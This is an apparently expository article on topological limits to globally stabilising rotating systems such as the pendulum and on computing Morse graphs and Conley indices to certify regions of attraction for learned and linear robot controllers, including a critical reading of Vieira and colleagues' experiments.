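The pendulum's state space is a cylinder rather than a ball, because the angle runs around a circle (−180° and 180° describe the same position) and the speed runs along a line. Friction slows a pole that spins very fast, so we can work with a cylinder X of finite length that f sends into its own interior.

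Suppose a continuous policy makes the upright position an attractor with a ball-like attracting block N. We take (X, N) as the index pair. Collapsing N leaves the loop around the cylinder intact. The map f moves every state forward by one second, and shortening that time to zero deforms f into the identity map. Throughout the deformation, the image of the loop winds around the cylinder once, so the matrix in dimension 1 is [1]. There is therefore an invariant set outside N, and the states in it never reach upright.

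This argument does not depend on the pendulum's mass, friction or motor size, and training cannot get around it. It also covers a digital controller that holds the torque constant between measurements, because one can shorten the holding time to zero in the same way.

*A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) proves the result for continuous-time systems without using the index. For the pendulum, the proof starts with a loop of states, with the pole at rest at every possible angle, and follows them all forward in time. If upright were stable and attracted every state, the loop would shrink to a point without tearing, which is impossible for a loop around a cylinder. The theorem applies to essentially any mechanism with a part that can rotate freely, including double pendulums and spacecraft. It also covers continuous controllers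 with internal memory, such as recurrent networks. Bhat and Bernstein used it to reject earlier claims of global stability for two spacecraft controllers, each of which has two equilibria.

The theorem excludes a policy that both attracts every state to upright and is stable, meaning that it keeps small disturbances small. It does not exclude attraction without stability, in which case the target has no small attracting block. Bhat and Bernstein give the example of an angle that changes at the rate sin²(θ/2). Every starting angle leads to 0, but a small push in the positive direction sends the system through almost a full turn before it returns.

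### Counting the other recurrent sets

The indices also limit which combinations of recurrent sets can occur. Jongeneel and Moulay (2023), in *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization*, present the general relation for continuous-time systems. Applied to a state space that traps its trajectories, it reads

sum of the indices of the Morse sets = index of the state space + (1 + t)Q(t)

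where Q is a polynomial whose coefficients are whole numbers, none of them negative. A ball-like state space has index 1, and the pendulum's cylinder has index 1 + t. An upright attractor contributes only 1, so the remaining Morse sets must supply at least a t. With a strong motor, a single saddle is enough, for instance the pole hanging straight down. The saddle attracts only a thin curve of states, and all others can reach upright.

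The weak motor of Vieira and colleagues adds a balance point on each side of upright. At zero speed, a continuous policy that stabilises upright must push the pole up when it is near the top, but at the horizontal gravity is stronger than the motor, so the forces must cancel somewhere in between. If these two balance points are ordinary saddles, the total so far is 1 + 2t, which does not satisfy the relation. The smallest additions that would satisfy it are another attractor, giving 2 + 2t, and a repelling equilibrium, giving 1 + 2t + t². A second attractor is a failure mode. A good swing-up policy instead makes the hanging position a repelling equilibrium, by driving the pole into wider and wider swings.

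The linear controller has three attractors and, by the earlier hand calculation, two saddles. This is one saddle short of the 3 + 3t that the cylinder requires, because the controller's torque is discontinuous. If the controller measures angles from −180° to 180°, the torque jumps from full strength in one direction to full strength in the other as the pole passes the bottom. Smoothing this jump, however steeply, creates an equilibrium at the bottom, which is the third saddle.

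*Obstructions to asymptotic stabilization* (Kvalheim, 2022) extends the theory from target points to any compact target set, such as the repeating cycle of states in a walking gait. If two systems share an attractor, the velocities of one system can be deformed near the attractor into those of the other without any velocity outside the attractor becoming zero. An engineer can therefore compare the velocities that a robot's actuators allow with those of any system known to have the target as an attractor. Kvalheim's example is a vehicle on a Möbius band that should converge to the centre line but can only drive forwards or backwards along a prescribed direction at each point. That direction makes two full turns along a closed curve beside the centre line, while a velocity that points straight at the line makes none, so no continuous policy works. The test misses some failures, because for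 a periodic motion with a given direction of travel it gives the same answer whether the motion attracts or repels nearby states.

### How discontinuous policies escape

The obstruction disappears if the torque is allowed to jump. *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* (2006) proves that a discontinuous stabilising policy exists under a controllability condition, which roughly requires that suitable inputs can steer every state to the target. But the jumps have to be in the right places. The linear controller's torque jumps at the bottom, and the controller still gets stuck on both sides of it.

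Whether a neural network policy jumps depends partly on its inputs. If a network with continuous activations receives the cosine and sine of the angle, it is continuous on the cylinder, so the obstruction applies. If it receives the angle itself, wrapped at ±180°, its torque will usually jump there. Letting the angle grow past 180° avoids the jump but causes what Bhat and Bernstein call unwinding. In their example, a body that has made two full turns is already in the right position, but the controller turns it back two full turns before it comes to rest.

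Near the cut, where the controller jumps, a small measurement error can reverse the torque, and repeated errors can reverse it repeatedly. Jongeneel and Moulay describe a remedy that uses two controllers and remembers which one is active. Each controller has a function that measures how far the state is from the goal. The system switches only when the active controller's value exceeds the other's by a fixed amount, so small errors cannot make it switch back and forth. Jongeneel and Moulay are less satisfied with continuous policies that succeed from almost every state. The states where these policies fail have zero area in an exact model, but under even small disturbances the set of states to avoid is no longer negligible.

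A policy with jumps also makes f discontinuous, whereas the theorems about margins and indices assume that f is continuous. *Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2026) develops the index for some systems with jumps.

### Proofs that use the index

Besides showing that a set is not empty, the index can help prove that equilibria, periodic orbits, connections between invariant sets and chaos exist. Gameiro and colleagues list theorems for each. These theorems often need extra conditions, many of which a computer can check.

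Mischaikow and Mrozek (1995), in *Chaos in the Lorenz equations*, used the Conley index to prove that the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, have chaotic solutions for parameters near (45, 54, 10). They studied the return map, which sends each point where a trajectory crosses the plane z = 53 to a later crossing. In this plane, they chose two rectangles that the map appeared to stretch across themselves and each other. For each small cell, a computer then found a set guaranteed to contain the cell's image despite rounding and integration errors. These sets were tight enough to show that the rectangles form an isolating neighbourhood and to determine its index.

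Each rectangle had the index of a saddle, but the index of the two together was not the sum of their indices. A theorem then implies chaos in a precise sense: for some fixed d, if one records which rectangle a trajectory is in at every dth return, every possible sequence of the two rectangles occurs. No simulation could establish this, since it concerns infinitely many trajectories, all of them unstable. Mischaikow and Mrozek point out that the proof does not show that the whole Lorenz attractor is chaotic.

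The main difficulty was that error bounds grow exponentially, as they also do for the pendulum's closed-loop map. An enclosure of a cell's image computed in one go was about a million times as wide as the cell. Mischaikow and Mrozek split the return trip into 22 shorter stages, which reduced this factor to about 30. Because the number of cells grows with the square of the factor, the split reduced it roughly a billionfold. They still needed about 700,000 cells for one rectangle, and the result for the other followed by symmetry.

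### Difficulties in computing it

Most software computes the index with coefficients in a field, such as the rational numbers, because the algebra is fast. Mischaikow and Weibel warn that this can lose information. In their example, a function of one variable has either two unstable fixed points, one of which reverses orientation, or a single unstable orbit that alternates between two points. The fixed points give a matrix with 1 and −1 on the diagonal, and the alternating orbit gives a matrix that swaps two coordinates. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 and −1, and they are equivalent over the rational numbers. But converting one into the other requires dividing by 2, so they are not equivalent over the integers. The index with integer coefficients therefore distinguishes the pair of fixed points from the alternating orbit.

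Mischaikow and Weibel prove that an algorithm can always decide whether two indices computed over the integers are equal, but identifying which index one has is hard even for many two-by-two matrices. The most general version of the index uses the shape of the collapsed space rather than its homology, and no algorithm can compare two such indices in general. The basic test still works, because a non-trivial index over the rational numbers proves that an invariant set exists.

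### What controller studies leave unused

Published studies of learned controllers appear to stop before computing Conley indices. In their first study, Vieira and colleagues group grid cells into recurrent components and find which components each remaining cell can reach, producing a Morse graph and regions of attraction. Their later study that fits a model to trajectories uses a similar four-step procedure, as does *MORALS* in its compressed state space.

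Other fields routinely attach a Conley index to each node. For example, *Topological-numerical analysis of global dynamics in the discrete-time two-gene Andrecut-Kauffman model* (2026) studies a model of two interacting genes using the resulting graph, which it calls a Conley–Morse graph. Indices can in principle be used with statistical models too, since *Conditioned Weiner Processes as Nonlinearities* (2022) defines them for maps drawn from a random process fitted to data.

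Omitting the indices makes little difference to the main question of which starting states reach the goal, because this can be determined from attracting blocks without homology. The omission matters more for diagnosing a policy, where indices would distinguish saddles that must exist on the real robot from nodes that may be artefacts of the grid. Indices would also provide a check on the whole computation with little extra computation. If the Morse graph of a continuous policy on the full cylinder has a single node, confined to a small region around upright, something has gone wrong, because the loop around the cylinder requires another node. The grid may have missed a possible transition, or the policy may have an unnoticed jump.

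Persistent homology can help judge which features to trust by recording how long each one survives as the scale of the analysis changes. Su and colleagues list a version based on the Conley index among its variants. Gameiro and colleagues suggest a similar test for fitted models. As the error allowance ρ increases, the Morse graph eventually becomes correct and stays correct, though it ends as a single node with no useful information. The value of ρ at which the graph becomes correct is unknown, but they suggest that features that persist as more data comes in may be trustworthy.

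## Computing a Morse graph from a policy

Guessing an attracting block for a policy with thousands of weights is much harder than checking one. Vieira and colleagues' algorithm finds the blocks automatically. It divides the state space into finitely many cells and replaces the closed-loop map f with a directed graph on those cells, which verification researchers would call a finite abstraction. The algorithm only needs a way to run the policy and the robot together for a time τ from chosen states, so it doesn't require a formula for either.

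A map of one variable is enough to show every step:

f(x) = arctan(4x) on the interval [−3, 3]

This map has attracting fixed points at about 1.393 and −1.393 and a repelling one at 0. Every trajectory that starts at a positive point converges to the right-hand attractor, and every trajectory that starts at a negative point converges to the left-hand one, so the right-hand basin is (0, 3]. The map sends the whole interval into [−1.488, 1.488], so trajectories cannot leave it.

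### Cells and arrows

We first divide the interval into six cells of width 1. Because f is increasing, the image of a cell is the interval between the images of its ends. From each cell we draw an arrow to every cell that its image touches. These are the arrows for the right half, and the left half is its mirror image:

| Cell | Image | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1.326] | [−1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 2] |
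| [1, 2] | [1.326, 1.446] | [1, 2] |
| [2, 3] | [1.446, 1.488] | [1, 2] |

The cell [0, 1] has an arrow to [−1, 0] because its image touches that cell at the single point 0.

A graph on the cells is an outer approximation of f if each cell's image lies in the interior of the union of the cells its arrows point to. Kalies and colleagues observe that this holds exactly when the graph contains every arrow drawn by the touching rule. A missing arrow can make the result false, while extra arrows only make it less precise.

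The graph has an arrow from each cell a trajectory visits to the next, so every trajectory follows a path in the graph. Proofs based on the graph rely on this property. The graph may also contain paths that no trajectory follows.

Vieira and colleagues divide a robot's state space into boxes, which serve as the cells, by splitting the range of each state variable into 2ᵏ equal intervals, where k can differ between variables. For an angle, they join the two ends of the range, so cells at −180° and 180° are neighbours.

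### Finding the recurrent cells

Two cells belong to the same strongly connected component if the graph has a path from each to the other. Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds all the components in one pass.

Suppose the algorithm starts from [0, 1] and follows arrows to unvisited cells, first to [−1, 0] and then to [−2, −1]. The only arrow from [−2, −1] leads back to itself, so the algorithm closes that cell off as a component. Back at [−1, 0], it finds an arrow to [0, 1], which it is still exploring, so these two cells lie on a loop. It then returns to [0, 1], follows the remaining arrow to [1, 2], and closes that cell off as a component. Finally, it closes off [−1, 0] and [0, 1] together as one component. The outermost cells each form their own component.

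A component is recurrent if it contains at least one arrow, which may be an arrow from a cell to itself. The outermost cells have no such arrow, so the algorithm drops them. The three recurrent components are the nodes of the Morse graph: [1, 2] and [−2, −1] at the bottom, and the pair of cells around 0 above both. Finding this order takes almost no extra computation, because Tarjan's algorithm completes a component only after completing every component it leads to.

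In their later study with fitted models, Vieira and colleagues give the running time as O(V + E + G²), where V is the number of cells, E the number of arrows and G the number of nodes in the Morse graph. Tarjan's algorithm visits each cell and each arrow once, which gives V + E. Comparing pairs of nodes to find their order gives G². In their first study, G was in the tens, so V and E dominated the running time.

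Halving the cell width in n dimensions multiplies the number of cells, V, by 2ⁿ. The number of arrows per cell stays roughly the same, because the images shrink along with the cells. Even with this growth, the slowest part is running the simulations or experiments that determine the arrows, according to Vieira and colleagues.

### Which starting cells reach an attractor

A cell counts towards the region of attraction of a bottom node only if every path from it ends in that node. Every trajectory from such a cell then enters the node's cells (Theorem 1 of Vieira and colleagues). This is because the trajectory follows an endless path through finitely many cells, so it must eventually stay in one recurrent component, and the bottom node is the only one it can reach. No arrow leads from a bottom node to cells outside it, because an endless path from those cells would have to end in a lower node.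 The node's cells are therefore an attracting block, and the trajectory converges to the attractor inside.

In the example, every path from [1, 2] or [2, 3] ends in [1, 2], so the theorem certifies [1, 3], two thirds of the right-hand basin. With cells of width 0.5, the image of [0.5, 1] is [1.107, 1.326], which lies inside the cell [1, 1.5], so the certified region grows to include [0.5, 1] and covers five sixths of the basin. Cells of width 0.25 certify eleven twelfths. The cell next to 0 is never certified, because its image touches the cell on the other side of 0.

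A path from a cell to the attractor is not enough to count the cell as part of the basin, because it doesn't prove that any particular trajectory follows that path. With cells of width 1, the graph has a path from [−1, 0] to [0, 1] and on to [1, 2], but counting [−1, 0] as part of the right-hand basin would produce a false positive, since every negative start goes left. The graph has no path from [−2, −1] to [1, 2], which proves that no start in [−2, −1] can ever reach [1, 2]. An engineer can use missing paths like this one to prove that a policy fails from certain starting states.

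An intermediate rule requires the attractor to be the only reachable bottom node, but allows paths to cycle forever in a higher node. This excludes convergence to any other attractor, but not a trajectory that gets stuck near a saddle.

Vieira and colleagues depart from the strict rule for a car controller whose trajectories can leave the state space. They add an escape node that represents everything outside, record the lowest nodes that each cell can reach instead of the highest, and then discard the cells whose only lowest node is the escape node. They describe the resulting estimate as conservative, but this step alone does not discard a cell with one path to the goal and another to the outside, because that cell has two lowest nodes. Theorem 1 does not cover the procedure.

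### Bounding images with a Lipschitz constant

The exact image of a cell is rarely available for a robot. Vieira and colleagues simulate from the corners of each cell and use a Lipschitz constant L to cover the states in between. In a cell with diagonal d, every state is within d/2 of some corner, so its image is within Ld/2 of that corner's image. They draw a ball of radius Ld/2 around each corner's image, then add an arrow from the cell to every cell that a ball touches. If L is at least the true Lipschitz constant, the result is an outer approximation.

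The steepest slope of arctan(4x) is 4, at x = 0. With L = 4 and cells of width 1, the balls have radius 2. The corners of [1, 2] map to 1.326 and 1.446, so the arrows from this cell now reach down to [−1, 0]. That cell in turn has arrows to all six cells, so everything merges into one node. The table compares the shares of the right-hand basin that the two ways of drawing arrows certify:

| Cell width | Exact images | Lipschitz rule with L = 4 |
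|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | none |
| 0.5 | 5/6 | none |
| 0.25 | 11/12 | 5/6 |

Most of this loss comes from using the same L everywhere. The slope on [1, 2] is at most 4/17, or about 0.24, so a ball of radius 0.12 is enough there. With a separate constant for each cell, the Lipschitz rule certifies two thirds of the basin even at width 1, the same fraction as with exact images.

### Spurious recurrence

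Loose image bounds are one cause of spurious (empty) nodes, which *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) also warns about. With the Lipschitz rule at width 0.25, the bound on the image of [0.25, 0.5] extends down to 0.285, so the cell has an arrow to itself even though every state in it moves to 0.785 or beyond in one step.

Slow motion has the same effect even when the images are exact. Vieira and colleagues illustrate their method with the map arctan(x) on [−3, 3], divided into five cells. The map's only recurrent state is 0, which attracts everything. But the image of the cell [0.6, 1.8] is [0.540, 1.064], which overlaps the cell itself, and the same is true of the cell [−1.8, −0.6] by symmetry. The Morse graph therefore has three nodes, two of which are spurious and have a trivial Conley index.

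Spurious nodes shrink the certified region, because the graph cannot rule out a path that circles in them forever. In this example only the middle cell passes the test, although the system converges to 0 from every starting point. Smaller cells do not necessarily help. When the cells are 0.01 wide, there are 60 spurious nodes, and they fill the space between the middle node and 0.31 on either side.

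Treating neighbouring nodes as one solves this. No arrow leaves the set of cells within 0.31 of 0, and every path from outside enters it, so every trajectory ends up within 0.31 of 0. This result is less precise about where the trajectories settle, but it covers the whole interval.

The time step τ also affects the result. Vieira and colleagues note that a very short step makes the map close to the identity, so the whole state space can appear as one attractor. A long step makes each simulation take more computation and can add arrows. They have no theory for choosing τ or the cell size in advance. In their experiments, they make the cells small enough for at least one to fit in the goal region and choose a step that keeps the total simulation time within a set limit.

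### Allowing for model error

If the modelled map may be wrong by up to ρ, we can widen the image of each cell by ρ in every direction before drawing arrows. The resulting graph, which Gameiro and colleagues call the ρ-minimal outer approximation, is valid for every continuous map within ρ of the model, including the true one. Like a margin, it also covers disturbances that change from step to step.

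For arctan(4x) with exact images, cells of width 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the widened image of [0.5, 1] is [1.007, 1.426], which still fits inside [1, 1.5]. The node around the right-hand attractor grows from [1, 1.5] to [1, 2], but the certified region is still five sixths of the basin, and the certificate now holds for every continuous map within 0.1 of the model.

When ρ reaches 0.607, the cell [0.5, 1] gains an arrow to [0, 0.5] and the two attractors merge into one node. This threshold is close to the true one, since subtracting 0.615 from f everywhere would destroy the right-hand attractor. If ρ is as large as the state space, every cell has an arrow to every other, so the Morse graph has only one node and is uninformative.

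The certified share can rise as the error allowance ρ grows. At ρ = 0.07, the cell [1.5, 2] gains an arrow to itself, but the attractor's cell does not yet have an arrow to [1.5, 2]. This creates a spurious node that cuts the certified share to one third, compared with five sixths at ρ = 0.1. Grouping the two nodes restores the share to five sixths.

The model error also limits the benefit of using smaller cells. Kalies and colleagues point out that the overshoot in the image of a cell is always smaller than ρ plus the grid size. Once the cells are much smaller than ρ, shrinking them further barely reduces this bound but makes the graph much larger. Each halving of the cell width multiplies both the number of cells and the number of cells within ρ of each image by about 2ⁿ, so the number of arrows grows by a factor of about 4ⁿ.

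### What makes the output a proof

The computed region is a certificate under four conditions:

- The image bound contains the image of every state in the cell.
- The error bound ρ holds at every state, not only at tested ones.
- Trajectories do not leave the state space.
- The closed-loop map is continuous.

The controller studies do not meet the condition on image bounds. Vieira and colleagues say that in practice only an estimate of L is available, and suggest simulating from a fine enough grid inside each cell instead. But the required grid spacing also depends on L. An estimate of L from samples can only err by being too low, which is unsafe, because the slope between two sampled points never exceeds the true constant. For arctan(4x) sampled at whole numbers, the steepest slope between neighbours is 1.33, about a third of the true value of 4.

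In their study with fitted models, Vieira and colleagues use the smallest box containing the images of a cell's corners, plus a confidence box around the image of its centre. The confidence level applies only at the centres. A box around the corner images can also miss part of the cell's true image. For example, the map 1 − x² sends both ends of [−1, 1] to 0 but the midpoint to 1.

Sound bounds can be computed when the network's weights and the robot's equations are known. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval and rounds outwards, so the result contains every possible value. It can pass a whole box of inputs through a network layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have centre c and half-widths r, the outputs before activation have centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces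 negative numbers with 0, is then applied to both ends of each interval.

These bounds can be loose. For the policy u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on a cell where x runs from 0 to 1, the two terms lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for a torque that is always exactly 1. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on the same x. Halving the cell also halves the width of the torque interval. Methods that carry linear expressions in x through the network, instead of intervals, give the exact answer here.

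The remaining step is to enclose the robot's motion over the time τ for every torque in the interval. Since the policy reacts to the changing state, the calculation has to divide τ into short stages and bound the torque again in each. Mischaikow and Mrozek used similar stages for the Lorenz equations.

A proved Lipschitz constant for the whole map would be simpler but often too large. For the physical pendulum of Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard, the earlier growth rate of 5.1 per second allows the distance between two states to grow by a factor of e^5.1, about 164, in one second, even at constant torque. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells covering all angles and speeds up to 2π radians per second, the ball around each corner's image would then have a radius of more than 120°, and nearly everything would merge. A step of a tenth of a second reduces the factor to about 1.7 but produces more spurious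 recurrence among slow states.

The error bound ρ raises a similar problem. Suppose the largest error at a set of test states is e and every state lies within δ of a test state. If the true map and the model have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the error everywhere is at most e + (L₁ + L₂)δ. But the true map describes a real machine whose equations nobody knows exactly, so L₁ can't be calculated from them.

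If some trajectories leave the state space, adding an escape node keeps the proof valid as long as the strict rule still applies. A cell that can reach only the goal node has no path to the escape node, so no trajectory from it leaves the state space.

Continuity matters less for the region of attraction than for the rest of the theory. The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the arrows, so trajectories still enter the bottom node and stay there when the policy is discontinuous, provided the image bounds cover both sides of each jump. The Lipschitz rule cannot give such bounds, because a discontinuous map has no Lipschitz constant. Without continuity, the long-run states inside the node may not form an invariant set, and the standard Conley index is not available.

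For robots that make and break contact, *Conley Index Theory for a Class of Hybrid Systems* restores continuity by replacing each sudden reset with a short artificial motion. This requires every trajectory that starts near a contact to reach it in a finite time that varies continuously with the starting state. A foot that can graze the ground without landing would violate this requirement. *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems* (2026) constructs outer approximations for hybrid systems, with an error allowance that shrinks to zero with the cell size.

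### The CMGDB software

Vieira and colleagues do these computations with CMGDB (Conley Morse Graph Database), a free package by Marcio Gameiro. The user supplies a function that takes a box and returns another that should contain the first box's image. The package then builds the graph and the order of its nodes, but the proof holds only if the returned boxes do contain the images.

Version 1.5.2 of *CMGDB*, released in August 2026, can report which nodes each cell can reach, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. One query returns the node's number if the cell can reach exactly one node, −1 if it can reach none, and −2 if it can reach several. For a bottom node, this is the "every path" test. Another query lists all the reachable nodes and could be used for the weaker rules. A separate function computes Conley indices, so a lack of software does not explain why controller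 studies don't use them.

By default, CMGDB stores the arrows at each level of grid refinement, which halves the number of map evaluations. Users short of memory can turn this off. Bernardo Rivas's fork of CMGDB accepts neural networks directly and evaluates them in large batches at the cell corners. This makes analysis much faster, but corner values alone do not give a sound bound on a cell's image.

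### Whole boxes of parameters at once

The word "database" in the name refers to computing Morse graphs over a range of parameters. The method divides the range into boxes and, for each box, draws an arrow wherever at least one parameter value in the box requires it, so the resulting graph is an outer approximation for every value in the box. Interval arithmetic treats an uncertain parameter as another interval input.

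With cells of width 0.5, the graph stays the same if the 4 in arctan(4x) is replaced with an unknown gain a between 3.2 and 4.6. The image of [0.5, 1] over all these gains is [1.012, 1.357], which is still inside [1, 1.5], and the other arrows do not change either. One graph therefore certifies five sixths of the right-hand basin for every gain in the range.

This is better than treating the unknown gain as a general model error, because the allowance ρ covers every map within that distance, including many that no value of the gain could produce. The maps for gains of 3.2 and 4 differ by up to 0.111, so ρ would have to be at least that large. That much widening gives [0.5, 1] an arrow to itself and removes it from the certified region.

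For the pendulum, an engineer could account for a battery losing voltage by dividing the range of possible torque limits into boxes. At low limits, the position where the linear controller gets stuck should appear as a separate bottom node if the cells are small enough. In the box where that attractor collides with the saddle and disappears, no valid graph can isolate it as a bottom node, because some maps in the box do not have it. The database would therefore show which torque limits are too close to the collision to determine whether the attractor exists.

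A complete database is possible for models of gene regulation, in which genes switch each other on and off, because each network has only finitely many combinatorial models. *Global Dynamics of Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) represents the parameter space as a graph with one model for each node. *Asynchronous Boolean models coarsely sample continuous dynamics of regulatory networks* (2026) reports computing times on one laptop core, including the time for Conley indices. A three-gene network has 2,352 parameter regions in its main class, and each takes 0.11 seconds, so a full database takes about four minutes. A six-gene network has about 15.4 billion regions, and each takes nine minutes, so a full database would take more than 260,000 years. The paper therefore examines random samples of the larger network's regions and their neighbours.

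A robot's mass, friction and torque limit usually have no natural division into finitely many boxes, so the engineer has to choose one. Dividing each parameter's range into ten intervals gives 1,000 boxes, and each box needs its own Morse graph. Wider boxes reduce the number of graphs, but those graphs are more likely to merge outcomes that the engineer needs to tell apart.

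## Experiments that query the simulator directly

Vieira and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to compute Morse graphs for robot controllers. In their 2022 experiments, they ran each controller in a simulator from the corners of every grid cell and used the results to draw arrows between cells, without fitting a model. They tested seven combinations of robot and controller, three of which included a neural network policy.

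### Robots, controllers and rival methods

The pendulum with the weak motor is the simplest of the three robots, with two state variables. The car has three, two for its position in a 20-by-20 square and one for its heading. It can steer up to 60° to either side but cannot reverse, and it must reach the centre of the square with a given heading. The acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its links, has four state variables.

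Each robot has a linear controller, and the pendulum and the car also have policies trained with soft actor-critic. The car has a third, hand-designed controller from a robotics textbook by Peter Corke. It sets the speed in proportion to the distance from the goal and computes the steering from two angles. This controller can bring a car to the goal if the car can reverse, but the car in these experiments cannot. The acrobot's trained policy could not get close enough to the goal in time, so Vieira and colleagues combined it with the linear controller.

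They scored every method against regions computed by simulation, as they did for the pendulum. For the acrobot under the linear controller, they simulated 58.1 million starts for up to 100 seconds each. For the hybrid acrobot, they used 50 values per variable, or 6.25 million starts, although the paper prints this as 625k. For the car, they simulated about 20 million starts, or 1 million for the learned policy, for up to 10 seconds each.

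The three rival methods all look for a Lyapunov function. Two ignore the limits on the motor and linearize the robot's equations near the goal. One of these then computes a quadratic function, and the other computes a sum-of-squares polynomial. Both methods need a formula for the controller, so Vieira and colleagues could not apply them to the learned policies.

The third competing method, the Lyapunov neural network of Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, also works when the controller is a black box. It starts from a small set around the target that the user already knows is safe. It then simulates from states outside the current region and retrains the network so that the region includes the states that return to it. The region can shrink during training.

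### What the Morse graphs found

The table compares the Morse graph with the Lyapunov network. It gives the share each method found as a percentage of the reference region, not of the whole state space.

| Robot and controller | Reference region, share of all states | Found by Morse graph | Found by Lyapunov network | Steps, Morse graph | Steps, Lyapunov network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear | 38.63% | 97.49% | 97.54% | 6.6 million | 667.1 million |
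| Pendulum, learned | 18.56% | 98.5% | 30.18% | 6.6 million | 341.9 million |
| Car, linear | 8.6% | 0% | 7.55% | 520 million | 9.9 million |
| Car, hand-designed | 70.65% | 86.69% | 10.23% | 13 million | 37.5 million |
| Car, learned | 100% | 100% | 91.47% | 520 million | 704.6 million |
| Acrobot, linear | 100% | 96.36% | 89.06% | 1.1 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Acrobot, hybrid | 100% | 98.75% | 13.79% | 2.1 billion | 533 million |

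The Morse graph did best on the learned pendulum policy, where it found more than three times as much of the region with about a fiftieth of the simulation steps. The grid has 65,536 cells, and neighbouring cells share corners, so running the simulator from each corner for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds takes about 6.6 million steps in total. Simulating the reference region took up to 1.6 billion steps.

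Vieira and colleagues write that their method needs one or two orders of magnitude less computation than the Lyapunov network, but this is true only for the pendulum. The saving is a factor of about five for the acrobot under the linear controller, three for the hand-designed car controller and 1.4 for the learned car policy. For the acrobot under the hybrid controller, their method took about four times as many steps as the Lyapunov network, though the network found little of the region of attraction.

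The two analytical methods did worse than both of these on the pendulum and the acrobot. With the linear controller, the quadratic function found 69.91% of the pendulum's region and the polynomial found 3.07%, while each found about a quarter of the acrobot's. For the car with the linear controller, the quadratic function found 21.78%, more than any other method. With the car's hand-designed controller, the polynomial found 41.36%, about four times the Lyapunov network's share but less than half of the Morse graph's.

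A Morse graph also describes the initial states from which a controller fails, whereas the Lyapunov methods describe only the region around the goal. For the learned pendulum policy, the graph left only 1.25% of the state space undecided. The goal region takes up about 18%, so the graph assigns the remaining 80% or so to other outcomes. An engineer can use the graph to see that the policy has failure modes and where they begin, which the training reward does not reveal.

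The undecided shares reported for the three rival methods are unreliable. The paper gives 61.33% for all three on the linear pendulum, although they found very different amounts of the goal region. That number is close to the share of states outside the reference region, so it probably doesn't measure what each method left undecided.

The graph for the linear pendulum has seven nodes. Three are at the bottom of the graph, matching the upright position and the two stuck positions. The other four form two pairs, each with one node above the other, whereas the hand calculation gives only one saddle on each side. The extra nodes may be artefacts of the grid or of the jump in the controller's torque at the bottom of the swing. Conley indices could have helped determine whether they are artefacts.

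### A perfect score and a zero for the same car

The car scored 100% with the learned policy and 0% with the linear controller, using the same number of grid cells and the same time step. Both scores are somewhat misleading.

With the learned policy, the Morse graph has a single attractor that every cell leads to. On a coarse grid, the attractor is shaped like a torus, because a car that reaches the goal facing the wrong way drives in a loop to correct its heading. On a finer grid, Vieira and colleagues could distinguish these long trajectories from true recurrence, and the attractor shrank.

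The 100% score measures the region of attraction but not the size of the attractor. A one-cell grid would score 100% for any robot that stays in its state space, because the cell would be both the attractor and its region of attraction. The score therefore means little without the attractor's volume, which the paper does not give for this policy.

Topology also limits how far the attractor can shrink. The heading, like the pendulum's angle, lies on a circle. If the policy is continuous and the car never leaves the square, an attractor that draws in every start must contain at least one state for every heading. A small attractor at the goal is then impossible, and some of the looping is real. Such an attractor can exist only if the policy jumps somewhere, for instance where the heading wraps around at 180°. The exceptions may form a very thin set, so the simulated starts could easily have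 missed them.

With the linear controller, the Morse graph also has a single attractor, but it fills 74% of the state space. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the grid, which they say needs more subdivisions. According to *Persistence of Morse decompositions over grid resolution for maps and time series* (2020), a coarser grid can merge nodes, which would explain the single attractor here, but it can also add a node.

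The failure is safe because the graph labels no start as reaching the goal, so it cannot produce a false positive. But the result is uninformative, since a car that could be anywhere in three quarters of the state space might be parked at the goal, circling it or driving away. The rival methods did produce false positives here because they assume that the goal is an attractor. Some cars that start close to the goal leave the square because they cannot back up.

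Even the weak statement that every car ends up in the 74% needs a condition, because some cars leave the square. The graph should therefore include an escape node, but the paper describes one only for the hand-designed controller.

### Changing the torque limit

Vieira and colleagues also analysed the linear pendulum at the three torque limits where one of its stuck positions approaches a saddle and then disappears. The method found the goal attractor and nearly all of its region each time. The share is given as 97% in the paper's figure caption and 99% in its text.

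They present this as evidence of robustness, but they computed each of the three graphs for a single torque limit, assumed to be known exactly. The test shows that the method keeps working close to a bifurcation, but it does not cover every limit in between. That would require computing a graph for a whole interval of torque limits at once.

### Two controllers built from the output

A region of attraction is also useful for combining controllers. If one controller reliably brings the robot into a second controller's region of attraction, then switching to the second lets the robot reach that controller's goal from more starting states.

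The hand-designed car controller reaches its goal from about 70% of starts. Vieira and colleagues chose another state inside this region of successful starts, at the edge of the square and facing the opposite way, and made it the goal of a second copy of the controller. The second copy's region contained every start that the first had missed. The combined controller drives towards the intermediate goal until the car enters the first region, then switches to the original goal. A further Morse graph indicated that the combined controller succeeds from the entire state space.

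This argument depends on the first region being free of false positives. If the car switches in a state that the graph wrongly includes, it may never reach the goal. The theorem on regions of attraction does not cover the rule used to discard escaping trajectories when computing that region, so the combined controller has strong numerical support but no proof.

For the acrobot, the trained policy could not get within 0.1 of the goal in the time limit, but according to the Morse graph it gets within 0.6 of it from every start. States that close are in the linear controller's region, so a hybrid can switch to that controller there. The linear controller alone already succeeded from every simulated start, but the hybrid is faster, with trajectories about half as long.

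Both acrobot graphs have a second node above the goal node. Vieira and colleagues attribute it to long trajectories that look recurrent at the grid's resolution. But Bhat and Bernstein's theorem covers double pendulums such as the acrobot, so if either controller were continuous, some states would never reach the goal, and part of the node would reflect real recurrence. A finer grid or a Conley index might show whether it does.

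### Why these results are estimates

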